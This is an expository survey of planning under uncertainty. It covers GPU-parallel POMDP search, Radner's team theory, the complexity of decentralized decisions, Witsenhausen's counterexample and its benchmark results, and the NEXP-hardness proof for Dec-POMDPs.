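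*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) avoids this with a planner called VOPP. It picks moves at random, favoring those it rates highly, so thousands of simulations can run at once without waiting for each other. VOPP runs entirely on a graphics processor and simulates up to 60,000 games in parallel. On three benchmark problems, it found near-optimal policies at least 20 times as efficiently as HyP-DESPOT, a parallel version of DESPOT, and more than 100 times as fast on some of them.

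This doesn't remove the exponential growth. In the sparse-sampling tree with 40 branches per level, a 100-fold speedup allows the search to go only one level deeper. Searching much deeper requires exploring fewer branches.

GPUs also slow down when simulations follow different paths through the code, because cores in the same group must then execute those paths one after another. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) describes this problem for interactive environments and instead uses parallel operations on CPUs for real-time autonomous driving.

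Other researchers are changing the simulator. *VOiLA* (2026) combines vectorized planning with learned diffusion models, a type of neural network that generates samples. More search in a learned simulator brings the agent closer to the best policy for that simulator, which may be a poor one in the real world if the simulator is wrong.

Language models can also serve as simulators, for example by playing the user when an assistant plans a conversation. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) reports that using them this way has become popular in tree search but argues that it is impractical. If each simulated reply took one second, 10,000 simulations of five replies each would take almost 14 hours when run one after another. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.

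## Two team members who each act once

Finding the best joint policy for two agents who see different things is NP-hard, even if each agent acts only once. Economists studied this case before computer scientists. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began with the team as a particularly simple form of organization, and Roy Radner worked out much of the mathematics.

Each member of a team sees one signal and takes one action, and all members receive the same payoff. Suppose there are two members. Write p(y₁, y₂) for the probability that they see signals y₁ and y₂, and r(y₁, y₂, u₁, u₂) for the payoff if they then take actions u₁ and u₂. If the members follow policies γ₁ and γ₂, they earn

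J(γ₁, γ₂) = Σ p(y₁, y₂) · r(y₁, y₂, γ₁(y₁), γ₂(y₂))

on average, where the sum runs over all pairs of signals.

### Two kinds of optimum

A joint policy (γ₁*, γ₂*) is a team optimum if no other joint policy beats it:

J(γ₁*, γ₂*) ≥ J(γ₁, γ₂) for all γ₁ and γ₂

It is a person-by-person optimum if neither member can improve it alone:

J(γ₁*, γ₂*) ≥ J(γ₁, γ₂*) for all γ₁, and J(γ₁*, γ₂*) ≥ J(γ₁*, γ₂) for all γ₂

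Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, but the reverse is not true. (In game theory, a person-by-person optimum is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players share one payoff.)

For example, suppose the state is L or R with equal probability and both members see it. Each then chooses L or R. They earn 10 if both actions match the state, 6 if both are the opposite of the state, and 0 if the actions differ. Each member has four policies, so there are 16 joint policies.

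If the members' actions differ in some state, they earn 0 there, and either can gain by switching. If they agree in a state, a member who switches alone reduces the payoff there to 0. The person-by-person optima are therefore the four joint policies under which the members agree in both states, worth 10, 8, 8 and 6. The pair earns 6 when both members always choose the opposite of the state, and neither can raise that payoff by changing policy alone.

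With n equally likely states, there are 2^n person-by-person optima but only one team optimum. For n = 20, there are about a million person-by-person optima, and their average value is 8.

### Radner's theorem

In 1962 Radner proved that for a large class of teams whose actions are numbers, every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum. The version of the theorem in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016), restated in terms of payoffs instead of costs, requires the payoff to be concave and continuously differentiable in the actions, along with some technical conditions. A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is never below the average of its values at those points. If the payoff is strictly concave, there is only one team optimum.

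Suppose that each member sees +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the two signals agree three times out of four. The payoff is

−(u₁ + u₂ − y₁ − y₂)² − u₁² − u₂²

so the members want their actions to add up to the sum of the signals, but large actions are costly. If member 2 plays k times its signal, member 1's best reply is to play 0.75 − 0.25k times its own. Starting from k = 0 and replying to each other in turn, the members use the multipliers 0.75, 0.563, 0.609, 0.598 and so on, which approach 0.6. By Radner's theorem, no other joint policy does as well as playing 0.6 times the signal.

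The theorem holds because, when both members change their policies slightly, the effect on a differentiable payoff is approximately the sum of the effects of each change alone. At a person-by-person optimum, neither change alone raises the payoff to first order, so making both changes doesn't either. Because the payoff is also concave, if it does not start to rise in some direction, it never rises in that direction.

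This argument can fail when the payoff is not differentiable. Suppose the payoff is the smaller of the two actions, u₁ and u₂, each between 0 and 1. This function is concave but not differentiable where u₁ = u₂. If both actions are 0, neither member can raise the payoff alone, although two actions of 1 would earn 1. A planner who chooses all the actions together can still solve some team problems of this kind. Radner's *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* shows by example how to do this when the payoff is polyhedral, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces.

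Radner also assumed, roughly, that the expected payoff stays finite when the policies change slightly. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that this assumption is too restrictive for some applications. Krainak, Speyer and Marcus relaxed Radner's conditions in *Static team problems* (1982). Their theorem covers some exponential costs with normally distributed signals, for which the best action is a constant plus a multiple of the signal.

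All these versions concern static teams, in which no member's action affects another's signal. If actions do affect signals, members can use their actions to communicate, as in Witsenhausen's two-step control problem.

Radner's argument also fails if the actions are discrete, because there is no small change from L to R. Randomizing creates intermediate choices but doesn't make the payoff concave. Suppose that in one state of the matching example, the members match independently with probabilities a and b. They earn

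10ab + 6(1 − a)(1 − b)

on average, which is 10 if both probabilities are 1 and 6 if both are 0, but only 4 if both are 1/2. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, stress that making the actions continuous does not remove the difficulty, because continuous teams can have several person-by-person optima too.

### Improving one policy at a time

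Alternating improvement is a simple way to look for good policies. The planner fixes member 2's policy and, for each signal y₁, gives member 1 the action u₁ with the highest value of

Σ p(y₁, y₂) · r(y₁, y₂, u₁, γ₂(y₂))

where the sum runs over y₂. Then it fixes member 1's policy and improves member 2's in the same way. With 100 signals and 10 actions per member, one round takes about 200,000 evaluations, although each member has 10^100 policies.

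The payoff never falls, and if the planner changes an action only when this raises the payoff, the process never returns to an earlier joint policy. It must therefore stop at a person-by-person optimum, which may be poor. If the policies in the matching example start at random, the members end up matching each state with probability 1/2. With n states, they reach the team optimum with probability 2^−n, so with 20 states the planner needs about a million random starts on average.

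The matching problem is trivial because both members see the state, so a planner can pick the best pair of actions for each state separately. The hard problems are those in which the members see different signals.

### Why the team optimum is hard to find

*On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) studies a version without probabilities or payoffs. A table lists the acceptable pairs of actions for every pair of signals, and the problem is to decide whether the members can always act acceptably without communicating. If they could share their signals, they could just look up an acceptable pair. Without communication, the problem is NP-complete, even if one member has only two actions and the other has three.

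Their proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. A simpler construction than theirs shows the idea:

1. Member 1 sees the name of a variable and answers "true" or "false".
2. Member 2 sees a clause and picks one of its three terms.
3. The actions are unacceptable only if member 2's term contains member 1's variable and member 1's answer makes that term false.

For example, if member 2 sees (x or not y or z) and picks "not y", member 1 must answer "false" whenever it sees y. Member 1 doesn't know which clause member 2 has seen, so it has to give each variable a single value. Member 2 can pick a true term for every clause only if these values satisfy the formula. An acceptable joint policy therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, there are only 10,000 pairs of signals but about 10^110 joint policies.

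The problem is in NP because a joint policy needs only one entry per signal, which makes it a short certificate.

If both members have only two actions, a planner can solve the 1982 problem in linear time. Each unacceptable pair then gives a rule such as "if member 1 plays L on signal 3, member 2 must play R on signal 5", and the planner can follow chains of these rules to check whether they contradict each other. But this works only if the members must succeed every time. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that maximizing the probability of success is NP-hard even with two actions each, by reduction from MAX-2-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-term clauses as possible.

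Their result holds even for a simple detection problem. Two sensors each send one bit to a center, which raises an alarm only if both bits are 1. Choosing the sensors' policies to minimize the probability of error is NP-hard, even if someone who saw both readings would never make a mistake.

The problem becomes easy if the two readings are independent once we know whether there is a threat. Each sensor's best policy is then to send a 1 if its reading is strong enough evidence of a threat. A sensor with 20 possible readings has 21 such threshold policies, so a planner has to compare only 441 pairs of policies instead of 2^40 (about 10^12).

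Tsitsiklis and Athans also looked for easy cases of the 1982 problem in which one member's signal reveals something about the other's. If both members measure the same quantity and their readings never differ by more than a fixed amount, a planner can solve the problem in polynomial time. But in general, the problem can be NP-complete even if each signal leaves only two or three possibilities for the other member's signal.

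Letting the members communicate adds the problem of planning their messages. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether two computers, each holding part of an input, can compute a given function of it by exchanging at most B bits. Tsitsiklis and Athans therefore suggest allowing some unnecessary messages, because this may save a lot of computation during planning.

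### Finding any person-by-person optimum

Tsitsiklis and Athans wrote in 1985 that person-by-person optima are arguably "relatively easy" to find. This is true if a small error is acceptable and the payoffs are in an explicit table. In the matching example, payoffs lie between 0 and 10. If the members change their policies only when the expected payoff rises by at least 0.01, they can make at most 1,000 changes. When they stop, neither can gain 0.01 or more by changing policy alone.

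Finding an exact person-by-person optimum is also easy if a table lists the payoff for every pair of complete policies. The largest entry is a team optimum, as Ghosh and Hollender (2024) point out for two-player games in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*. But if each member has 20 possible signals and two actions, the table has about 10^12 entries.

A table organized by signals is much smaller. In this case, we can treat each signal of each member as a separate player who chooses the action for that signal. A member can improve its policy only if it can improve its action for some signal, so the person-by-person optima are the equilibria of this larger game. This game is a network coordination game, in which the players are the vertices of a graph. The two players on each edge receive a common payoff that depends on their actions, and each player's total payoff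 is the sum of the payoffs from its edges.

On general graphs, finding an equilibrium in which no player randomizes is PLS-complete. In a PLS ("polynomial local search") problem, the task is to find a solution that no small change improves, and a fast program can check for improvements. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PLS-complete problem. *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games* (2022) reports that the problem remains PLS-complete when no player has more than five neighbors. However, it also reports that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the max-cut game, a type of network coordination game, when every player has three neighbors.

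Small random changes to the payoffs make the problem easier. *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (2018) used this to find equilibria in polynomial or quasi-polynomial time. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) considers players who improve their actions one at a time, and bounds the expected running time by a constant times

k^(4Δ+6) · n · m² · φ

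for n players with k actions each and m edges, where Δ is the largest number of neighbors and φ grows as the random changes get smaller. With two actions and at most five neighbors, the first factor is 2^26, or about 67 million. This is large, but it does not grow with the number of players.

Allowing the players to randomize adds equilibria. In one state of the matching example, if both members match with probability 3/8, they earn 3.75 and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020) showed that finding an equilibrium, randomized or not, is complete for CLS ("continuous local search") in congestion games, where players share resources such as roads. CLS contains the problems that are in both PLS and PPAD, the class that captures the search for Nash equilibria in general games. Ghosh and Hollender explain that such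 problems can't be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, because a solution always exists and is easy to check. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, CLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

The 2020 proof needed payoffs that depend on five players at once. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, September 2026) proved that the problem is CLS-complete for network coordination games too, even with two actions per player. This had been open since 2011.

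The reduction by Anagnostides and colleagues starts from the problem of finding a point where a quadratic polynomial satisfies the first-order conditions for a local optimum. A game with payoffs on edges can produce a product xy of two players' probabilities but not a square x², because no player shares an edge with itself. They therefore use two copies of each variable, replace x² with xy, and add players that act as switches. If an equilibrium sets some switch strictly between 0 and 1, the corresponding copies agree and give a solution for the polynomial. If every switch is at 0 or 1, the switches encode a local optimum on a fine grid, from which a program can recover a solution.

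These theorems don't settle how hard it is to find an exact person-by-person optimum for two members, because they allow edges between any two players, while every edge in the two-member graph connects a signal of one member to a signal of the other.

Ghosh and Hollender prove CLS-completeness for two players in a different case, where both must choose their actions with the same probabilities. This restriction matters for copies of one agent that share a policy. Their hardness result applies when the permitted error is exponentially small. If it is only polynomially small, gradient descent finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) finds the same difference between exact and approximate solutions for one type of equilibrium of a single agent that forgets.

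The required accuracy can matter even more when the actions are numbers and the input is a program that computes the payoff. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2026) studies the search for a pair of actions where neither of two members can raise the payoff by more than ε by moving at most r. The problem is CLS-complete if ε is at least r² (0.0001 for r = 0.01). If ε is r^3.5 (0.0000001 for the same r), it is complete for FP^NP, the class of search problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it may call a solver for NP problems. The stricter problem is harder because its instances can encode global optimization problems, even though the members only consider small moves.

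## Witsenhausen's two-step control problem

Radner's theorem guarantees that every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum, but it applies only when no member's action affects another member's signal. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) describes a team that violates this condition. Its two controllers each make one decision about a single number, yet nobody has found an exact optimal joint policy for the standard version.

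### The problem

The state starts at a random number x₀, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it. The second controller sees the new state through noise v, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and subtracts u₂:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁
y = x₁ + v
x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The action u₁ may depend only on x₀, and u₂ only on y. The team wants to minimize the expected value of

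k²u₁² + x₂²

The first controller knows the state but is penalized for changing it, while the second can change it without penalty but doesn't know its exact value.

The dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is normal (Gaussian). When one controller makes all the decisions and remembers everything it has seen, the best rule for such a problem is linear, apart from a possible constant. Witsenhausen reports that some people expected a linear rule to be best even without these conditions on the controller. His problem shows that the memory condition is essential. The two controllers can be seen as a single controller that forgets x₀ before its second action. If the second controller knew x₀, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero.

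### Linear rules against steps

Suppose that the first controller multiplies the state by λ, so that x₁ = λx₀. The second controller's best estimate of x₁ is then a fixed multiple of y, and the expected cost is

k²σ²(1 − λ)² + λ²σ²/(1 + λ²σ²)

The standard test case has k = 0.2 and σ = 5, so k²σ² = 1. Leaving the state alone (λ = 1) gives a cost of 25/26, or 0.9615, and moving it to zero (λ = 0) gives a cost of 1. The minimum cost for a linear rule is 0.96, at both λ = 0.958 and λ = 0.042. This is hardly better than when the first controller does nothing.

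Witsenhausen's alternative is to move the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The distance moved is the difference between |x₀| and 5, and its average square is

E(|x₀| − 5)² = 25 − 10 · E|x₀| + 25

The average of |x₀| is 5√(2/π), or 3.989, so this comes to 10.106. Multiplying by k² = 0.04 gives a cost of 0.4042 for the first step.

The second controller now only has to tell +5 from −5. If it chooses by the sign of y, it is wrong only when the noise exceeds 5 in the opposite direction, which happens about three times in ten million. Each mistake gives a squared error of 100, so mistakes add 0.00003 on average. The total is 0.404, less than half the total for the best linear rule.

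Other pairs of values give an even lower cost. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) calculates that the best symmetric pair, close to ±4, gives a cost of about 0.3648.

Using more values lowers the cost further because the first controller doesn't have to move the state as far. Suppose it moves x₀ to the nearest of ±3.5, ±10.5, ±17.5 and so on, which are 7 apart. The average squared distance is about 7²/12, or 4.08, which adds 0.163 to the cost. The second controller rounds y to the nearest of the same values. It picks the wrong one when the noise exceeds 3.5 in either direction. This happens with probability about 0.0005 and gives a squared error of 49, so mistakes add 0.023. The total is 0.186.

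The advantage over linear rules can be much larger. With k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear rule has a cost of 0.9999, while rounding to values 10 apart has a cost of about 0.0009. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) recounts Mitter and Sahai's result that the ratio of linear to nonlinear cost has no upper limit.

### An action that carries a message

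When the first controller moves the state to +5 or −5, it also tells the second controller which side the state is on. Control theorists call this signaling. The controllers have no separate channel, so the first can send a message only by moving the state, which the objective penalizes. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) argues that the main difficulty remains even if the controllers have an external channel.

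Nonlinear signaling helps here because the second controller has to estimate x₁, and the first controller can choose values of x₁ that are easy to tell apart. If the second controller had to estimate x₀ instead, the cost would be k²u₁² + (x₀ − u₂)², and rounding would destroy information that it needs. This cost contains no product of u₁ and u₂, while Witsenhausen's contains −2u₁u₂. Bansal and Basar (1987) proved in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited* that linear rules are optimal when there is no such product, even though each controller has the same information as in Witsenhausen's problem.

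In a longer chain, a controller may have to use the same action to respond to an earlier controller's message and to send one to a later controller. Zhu and Başar study three controllers with k = 0.2 and σ = 5, and restrict the first two to linear rules. They find three local minima. In the best one, which has a cost of 0.901, the first controller roughly halves the state and the second subtracts three quarters of what it observes. In the other two, which each have a cost of 0.958, either the first or the last controller makes nearly all the correction.

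### Two separate failures

The best linear pair is a person-by-person optimum. If the second controller's rule is linear, the first controller minimizes a quadratic function of its action, and its best reply is linear. If the first controller's rule is linear, x₁ and y are jointly normal, and the best estimate of x₁ from y is also linear. So neither controller can reduce the objective below 0.96 alone, although other pairs of rules reduce it to about 0.167. A planner that improves one rule at a time makes no progress from the best linear pair.

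The cost is also not convex in the pair of rules. The two best linear pairs, x₁ = 0.958x₀ with u₂ = 0.958y and x₁ = 0.042x₀ with u₂ = 0.042y, each cost 0.96. If the cost were convex, their average, x₁ = 0.5x₀ with u₂ = 0.5y, would cost at most 0.96. It costs 2.06, or 1.11 if the second controller then switches to its best reply.

Either failure can occur without the other. The team whose payoff was the smaller of two actions had a poor person-by-person optimum even though its payoff was concave (equivalently, its cost was convex). Witsenhausen's cost is not convex for any k, but Lu and Li prove that a linear pair is the team optimum whenever k is large enough. The threshold is about 1.98 for σ = 5, almost ten times the standard value of k. For σ up to 1/2, a linear pair is optimal for every k.

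### The discrete version

*Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) studies a version of the problem in which the states, noise and actions are whole numbers and a table lists the probabilities of x₀ and v. It proves that deciding whether some pair of rules has a cost of at most B is NP-complete.

Their reduction starts from a matching problem. The input is a list of n sets, each containing three of m elements. The task is to divide the sets into three groups so that no two sets in the same group overlap and the first group covers every element. The control problem then works as follows:

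1. There is one possible starting state for each element of each set, 3n in total, all equally likely.
2. Errors in the second step are so expensive that the second controller must always cancel the state exactly. Two different starting states must therefore never produce the same observation, whatever the noise.
3. The possible noise values are chosen to make this demanding. The three states that belong to one set have to move by the same amount, and states that stand for the same element in different sets have to move by different amounts.
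4. The budget B is just enough to move 3n − m of the states by one unit. At most one state per element can stay where it is, so exactly m states stay and the rest move by +1 or −1.

The first group consists of the sets whose states stay, the second of those whose states move up, and the third of those whose states move down.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis took this as explaining why earlier attempts to compute a solution had failed. However, the theorem concerns a family of problems with arbitrary probability tables, while the standard case is a single problem with normal distributions. They expected a similar result for the continuous problem only if the distributions didn't have to be normal.

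They did prove a hardness result for continuous static teams, in which signals and actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and small changes in them cause only small changes in cost. There is an algorithm that approximates the optimal cost of every such team to within ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε, if and only if P = NP.

*On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) shows that the discrete version is hard even to approximate. With n equally likely starting states and at most n² equally likely noise values, it is NP-hard to find a pair of rules whose cost is within a factor of n^(2−ε) of the optimum.

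### The numerical record

The standard case became a benchmark for optimization methods, and the table shows how the lowest known cost fell. The figures up to 2014 come from *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose, 2014), and the last comes from *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019).

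| Year | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Two values, +5 and −5 | 0.404253 |
| 1999 | Ordinal optimization, four values | 0.190 |
| 2001 | Approximating networks | 0.1701 |
| 2001 | Hierarchical search | 0.1673132 |
| 2009 | Learning in a game with a common payoff | 0.1670790 |
| 2011 | Iterative source-channel coding | 0.16692462 |
| 2014 | Deterministic annealing | 0.16692291 |
| 2019 | Local search | 0.166897 |

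Much of the improvement after 1999 came from giving the steps a slight slope. On a flat step, the first controller moves the state to the step's central value. If it instead stops short by a fraction α of the distance, it saves effort, but the second controller can barely detect the remainder and leaves most of it uncorrected. The cost per unit of squared distance is then about k²(1 − α)² + α², which is lowest at α = k²/(1 + k²), or 0.038. This lowers the cost from 0.04 to 0.0385. The second controller can also do better than rounding by accounting for how common each step is.

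Mehmetoglu and colleagues used deterministic annealing, which begins with a single linear piece and assigns starting states to pieces at random. The method then gradually reduces the randomness, which makes the search less likely to get stuck in a poor local minimum. As the randomness falls, pieces split and new steps appear. The method found a fifth step on each side of zero, which lowered the cost by only 0.0000003.

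Tseng's program adjusts both rules one observation at a time. It either changes the current action slightly or copies the action at a nearby observation, which lets a point jump from one step to the next. The resulting rules are very close to those in *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's counterexample* (Tseng and Tang, 2017), which Tseng describes as the best known.

Between 2001 and 2019, the lowest known cost fell by about 0.25%. Differences in the fifth decimal place may partly come from how each program approximates the integrals.

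### What is known about the optimum

Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists. Wu and Verdú showed in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2011) that x₁ must strictly increase with x₀ under such a pair, so x₁ can't have flat steps.

Lu and Li's preprint, from October 2026, proves that below their threshold for k, no optimal first rule consists of finitely many pieces built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Under any rule of that kind, the ratio x₁/x₀ would approach a limit as x₀ grows, but under an optimal rule it keeps fluctuating. So none of the rules in the table can be exactly optimal. The theorem doesn't show that they are noticeably worse than the optimum, because very large values of x₀ are extremely rare.

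A lower bound on the cost limits how much known policies could still be improved. Witsenhausen derived one by supposing that both controllers learn the size of x₀, so that only its sign is hidden from the second. Extra information can't raise the optimal cost, so the optimal cost of this easier problem is a lower bound for the original. Solving the easier problem numerically for each size and averaging the results gives a bound of about 0.02 in the standard case.

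In 2008 Grover and Sahai used information theory to analyze a version in which the state is a long list of numbers, and their bounds improve on Witsenhausen's for some values of k and σ. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (Grover, Park and Sahai, 2010) then gave a bound that holds for lists of any length, including a single number. For the original problem, numerical calculations show that the cost of rounding to evenly spaced values is at most 8 times this bound for all k and σ. A good approximation is therefore easy to find with normal distributions, although finding one is NP-hard for the probability tables in Olshevsky's theorem.

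## Two agents who act over time without communicating

When two team members act for many steps instead of once, a joint policy is no longer a short certificate, because each member needs an action for every history. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the threshold problem is then NEXP-complete, for two agents or any larger fixed number. (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman presented the theorem at a conference in 2000, and the journal version of 2002 added Givan as an author.)

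The theorem holds even for Dec-MDPs, which are Dec-POMDPs in which the agents' observations, taken together, always determine the state. If the agents could pool their observations at every step, they would face an MDP, which a planner can solve in polynomial time.

### Checking a joint policy

The proof that the problem is in NEXP uses the joint policy as the certificate. The policy consists of one table per agent, which lists an action for every history. To check it, we can treat the team as a single agent that receives all the observations and takes all the actions. The tables fix every action, so we only have to compute the probability of each state after each combination of histories and add up the expected rewards.

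In the two-robot corridor with T = 10, the tables have 2,046 entries in total, and there are about 350,000 pairs of histories to go through. Both numbers grow exponentially with T, which is within the time bound for NEXP.

### The tiling game

Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem is NEXP-hard by reducing a tiling problem to it. The input gives the width n of a square grid, a list of tile types, and rules about which types may be adjacent horizontally and vertically. One corner cell must have type 0. The question is whether tiles can fill the whole grid without breaking a rule.

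The input gives n in binary, so a few digits can describe a very large grid. The tiling problem is NEXP-complete because a tiling of such a grid can record a long computation. Each row describes the computer's memory at one moment, and the rules allow only rows that follow correctly from the one before.

For example, let n = 4 and allow any vertical neighbors. From left to right, type 1 may follow type 0, type 2 may follow type 1, and type 0 may follow type 2. Filling every row with 0, 1, 2, 0 works. If we drop the rule that 0 may follow 2, no tiling exists, because nothing can follow a 2.

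The reduction turns such a problem into a game for two agents, who lose a point for every error and can never gain one. The game has five phases:

1. **Select.** The process picks one bit position in each agent's future cell address, along with the value of that bit. These are the only address bits it will store. Storing both addresses in full would take at least n⁴ states, too many for a fast reduction to write down.
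2. **Generate.** The process draws a random cell for each agent and reveals its address, bit by bit, to that agent alone. This prevents either agent from choosing a tile to suit the other's cell.
3. **Query.** Each agent names a tile type for its cell. The process has not yet compared the two cells, so the agents can't base their answers on the result.
4. **Echo.** The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit, and the process works out whether the cells are the same, neighbors or neither. An agent might want to avoid the test by claiming a distant cell. But it loses a point if it gets the selected bit wrong, and it doesn't know which of its own bits that is.
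5. **Test.** The agents lose a point if they named different types for the same cell, if they broke a rule about neighbors, or if both had the corner cell and did not name type 0. This prevents them from answering without a valid tiling.

The process can compare the addresses without storing them. Adding 1 to a binary number turns the 1s at its end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1. If the agents give their addresses starting with the lowest bit, the process only has to track whether the two addresses follow this pattern.

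If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on one in advance and never lose a point. If none exists, every joint policy has some chance of losing a point, so its expected reward is below 0. The threshold problem with K = 0 therefore has the same answer as the tiling problem.

If the agents fill every row with 0, 1, 2, 0 in the impossible version of the example, they lose a point when agent 1 gets the third cell of a row and agent 2 gets the fourth cell of the same row. This happens for 4 of the 256 pairs of cells, so their expected reward is −1/64.

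An agent that knew both cells could do better without any tiling by answering 0 and 1 if the second cell is immediately to the right of the first, and 0 for both otherwise. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, notes that the proof fails for this reason if the agents ever learn both locations.

The agents do learn a little about each other's cells. Because the game is a Dec-MDP, at least one agent must see each stored bit, and each agent sees the bit from the other's address. If that bit differs from the bit in the same position in its own address, the agent knows that the cells are different and may be able to depart safely from the agreed tiling.

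Bernstein and colleagues therefore consider the cases where the two bits match. The other agent might then have the same cell, so both agents must have the same fixed answer for that cell. These answers define a single tiling. Neighboring cells are in the same row or column, so their addresses share at least one bit, and the process sometimes selects a shared bit for both agents. The game can therefore detect any violation of the rules in this tiling.

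The game lasts 4 log₂ n + 4 steps. For n = 2^20, that is 84 steps, with 41 to generate the addresses, 40 to echo them, and one for each of the other phases. The agents can avoid all risk of a penalty only if they have agreed on a tile for each of about 1.1 trillion cells. A game of 164 steps has about 10^24 cells, but only about eight times as many reachable states as the 84-step game.

### Why the tree walk fails

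The tree walk for one agent can erase each branch after evaluating it, because the best action after one history does not depend on what the agent would do after a different history.

With two agents, each branch corresponds to a pair of histories. Agent 1 must act the same way in all branches where its own history is the same, whatever agent 2 has seen. The planner can put those branches in one group, but agent 2's histories then recur in many groups, and agent 2 must act the same way wherever a given history recurs.

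Suppose the planner has agent 2 answer "type 1" for the pair (cell 5, cell 6) in the tiling game. Agent 2 must then give the same answer when the planner later reaches (cell 2, cell 6) or (cell 6, cell 6). The planner therefore has to store agent 2's answer for every cell, which takes 16 entries in the small game and about a trillion in the 84-step game. Trying every possible table would take far longer than filling in one, because with three tile types the number of tables has more than 500 billion digits.

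If we fix one agent's table, the other agent's problem becomes a POMDP whose hidden state includes the first agent's history. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) mentions JESP (Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies), an algorithm by Nair and colleagues (2003) that finds a locally optimal joint policy. As with one-shot teams, such a policy may be far from the team optimum.

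### One prover and two provers

Complexity theorists had already found a similar jump in interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions provers with unlimited computing power, who try to convince it that the answer to some problem is yes. Shamir proved that a verifier with one prover can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, the theorem behind the approximation result for POMDPs. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed in 1991 that a verifier with two provers who cannot communicate can check exactly the problems in NEXP. These are the same classes as for planning with one agent and with two, respectively.

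A single prover can adapt each answer to all the questions so far. Two provers in separate rooms each hear only their own questions, so each prover's answers can depend only on those, as if it were reading the answers from a table. The verifier can compare the two tables by sometimes asking both provers the same question, even though the full tables would be far too long for it to read.

Unlike a verifier, which can store its questions, the process in the tiling game can't store the addresses, because the reduction has to list every state and storing them would require too many. The agents therefore repeat the addresses in the echo phase.

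Two-prover proofs also detect false claims more reliably than the tiling game does. If the correct answer is no, the provers succeed with only a small probability, whatever they do. In the tiling game, if a grid with a trillion cells has a tiling with just one forbidden pair of neighbors, agents who use it lose a point only about once in 10^24 games.

### What the theorem rules out

The two-agent problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, while for one agent with a fixed horizon this depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE. NP and NEXP are also known to differ, so even when a good joint policy exists, there is in general no short certificate of any kind to prove it.

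Ruling out an exponential-time algorithm requires assuming that EXP ≠ NEXP. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply EXP = NEXP.

Nobody has proved that planning for two agents is harder than planning for one, though this would follow if PSPACE ≠ NEXP, as most theorists believe. Bernstein and colleagues therefore describe their theorem as stronger evidence that there is no efficient way to convert a Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP.

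If the horizon is not required to be smaller than the number of states, the problem is still NEXP-hard, but the paper leaves its exact complexity class open.

### Approximation, competition and no deadline

The loss in the tiling game can be so small that the game does not show that a nearly optimal joint policy is hard to find. Goldman and Zilberstein report that Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein proved in 2003 that even approximating the optimum of a Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete.

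For teams whose process has a compact description, the theorem about two provers gives a direct proof of hardness. The verifier can serve as the process, because the description doesn't have to list every state, and the agents act as the provers and earn 1 point if the verifier accepts. Their best expected score is then 1 if the answer is yes and, with a suitable proof system, below 1/2 if it is no. Any algorithm that could distinguish these two cases could solve every problem in NEXP.

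Competition can make planning harder. Allen describes a 2008 result by Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk about two opposing teams with at least two members each. The problem is to decide whether the first team has a joint policy that gives each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the second team does. It is complete for NEXP^NP, the class of problems that a NEXP algorithm can solve if it can also call a solver for NP problems. The algorithm guesses the first team's tables and uses the solver to check whether the second team has a reply that defeats them.

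The proof uses a harder tiling problem, deciding whether some valid tiling has a bottom row that is not the top row of any valid tiling. The first team has to know a valid tiling. The second team can deny the first a positive reward by knowing a valid tiling whose top row matches the first team's bottom row. Each team needs two members because a single member would know all the cells its team was asked about and could give consistent answers without knowing a valid tiling.

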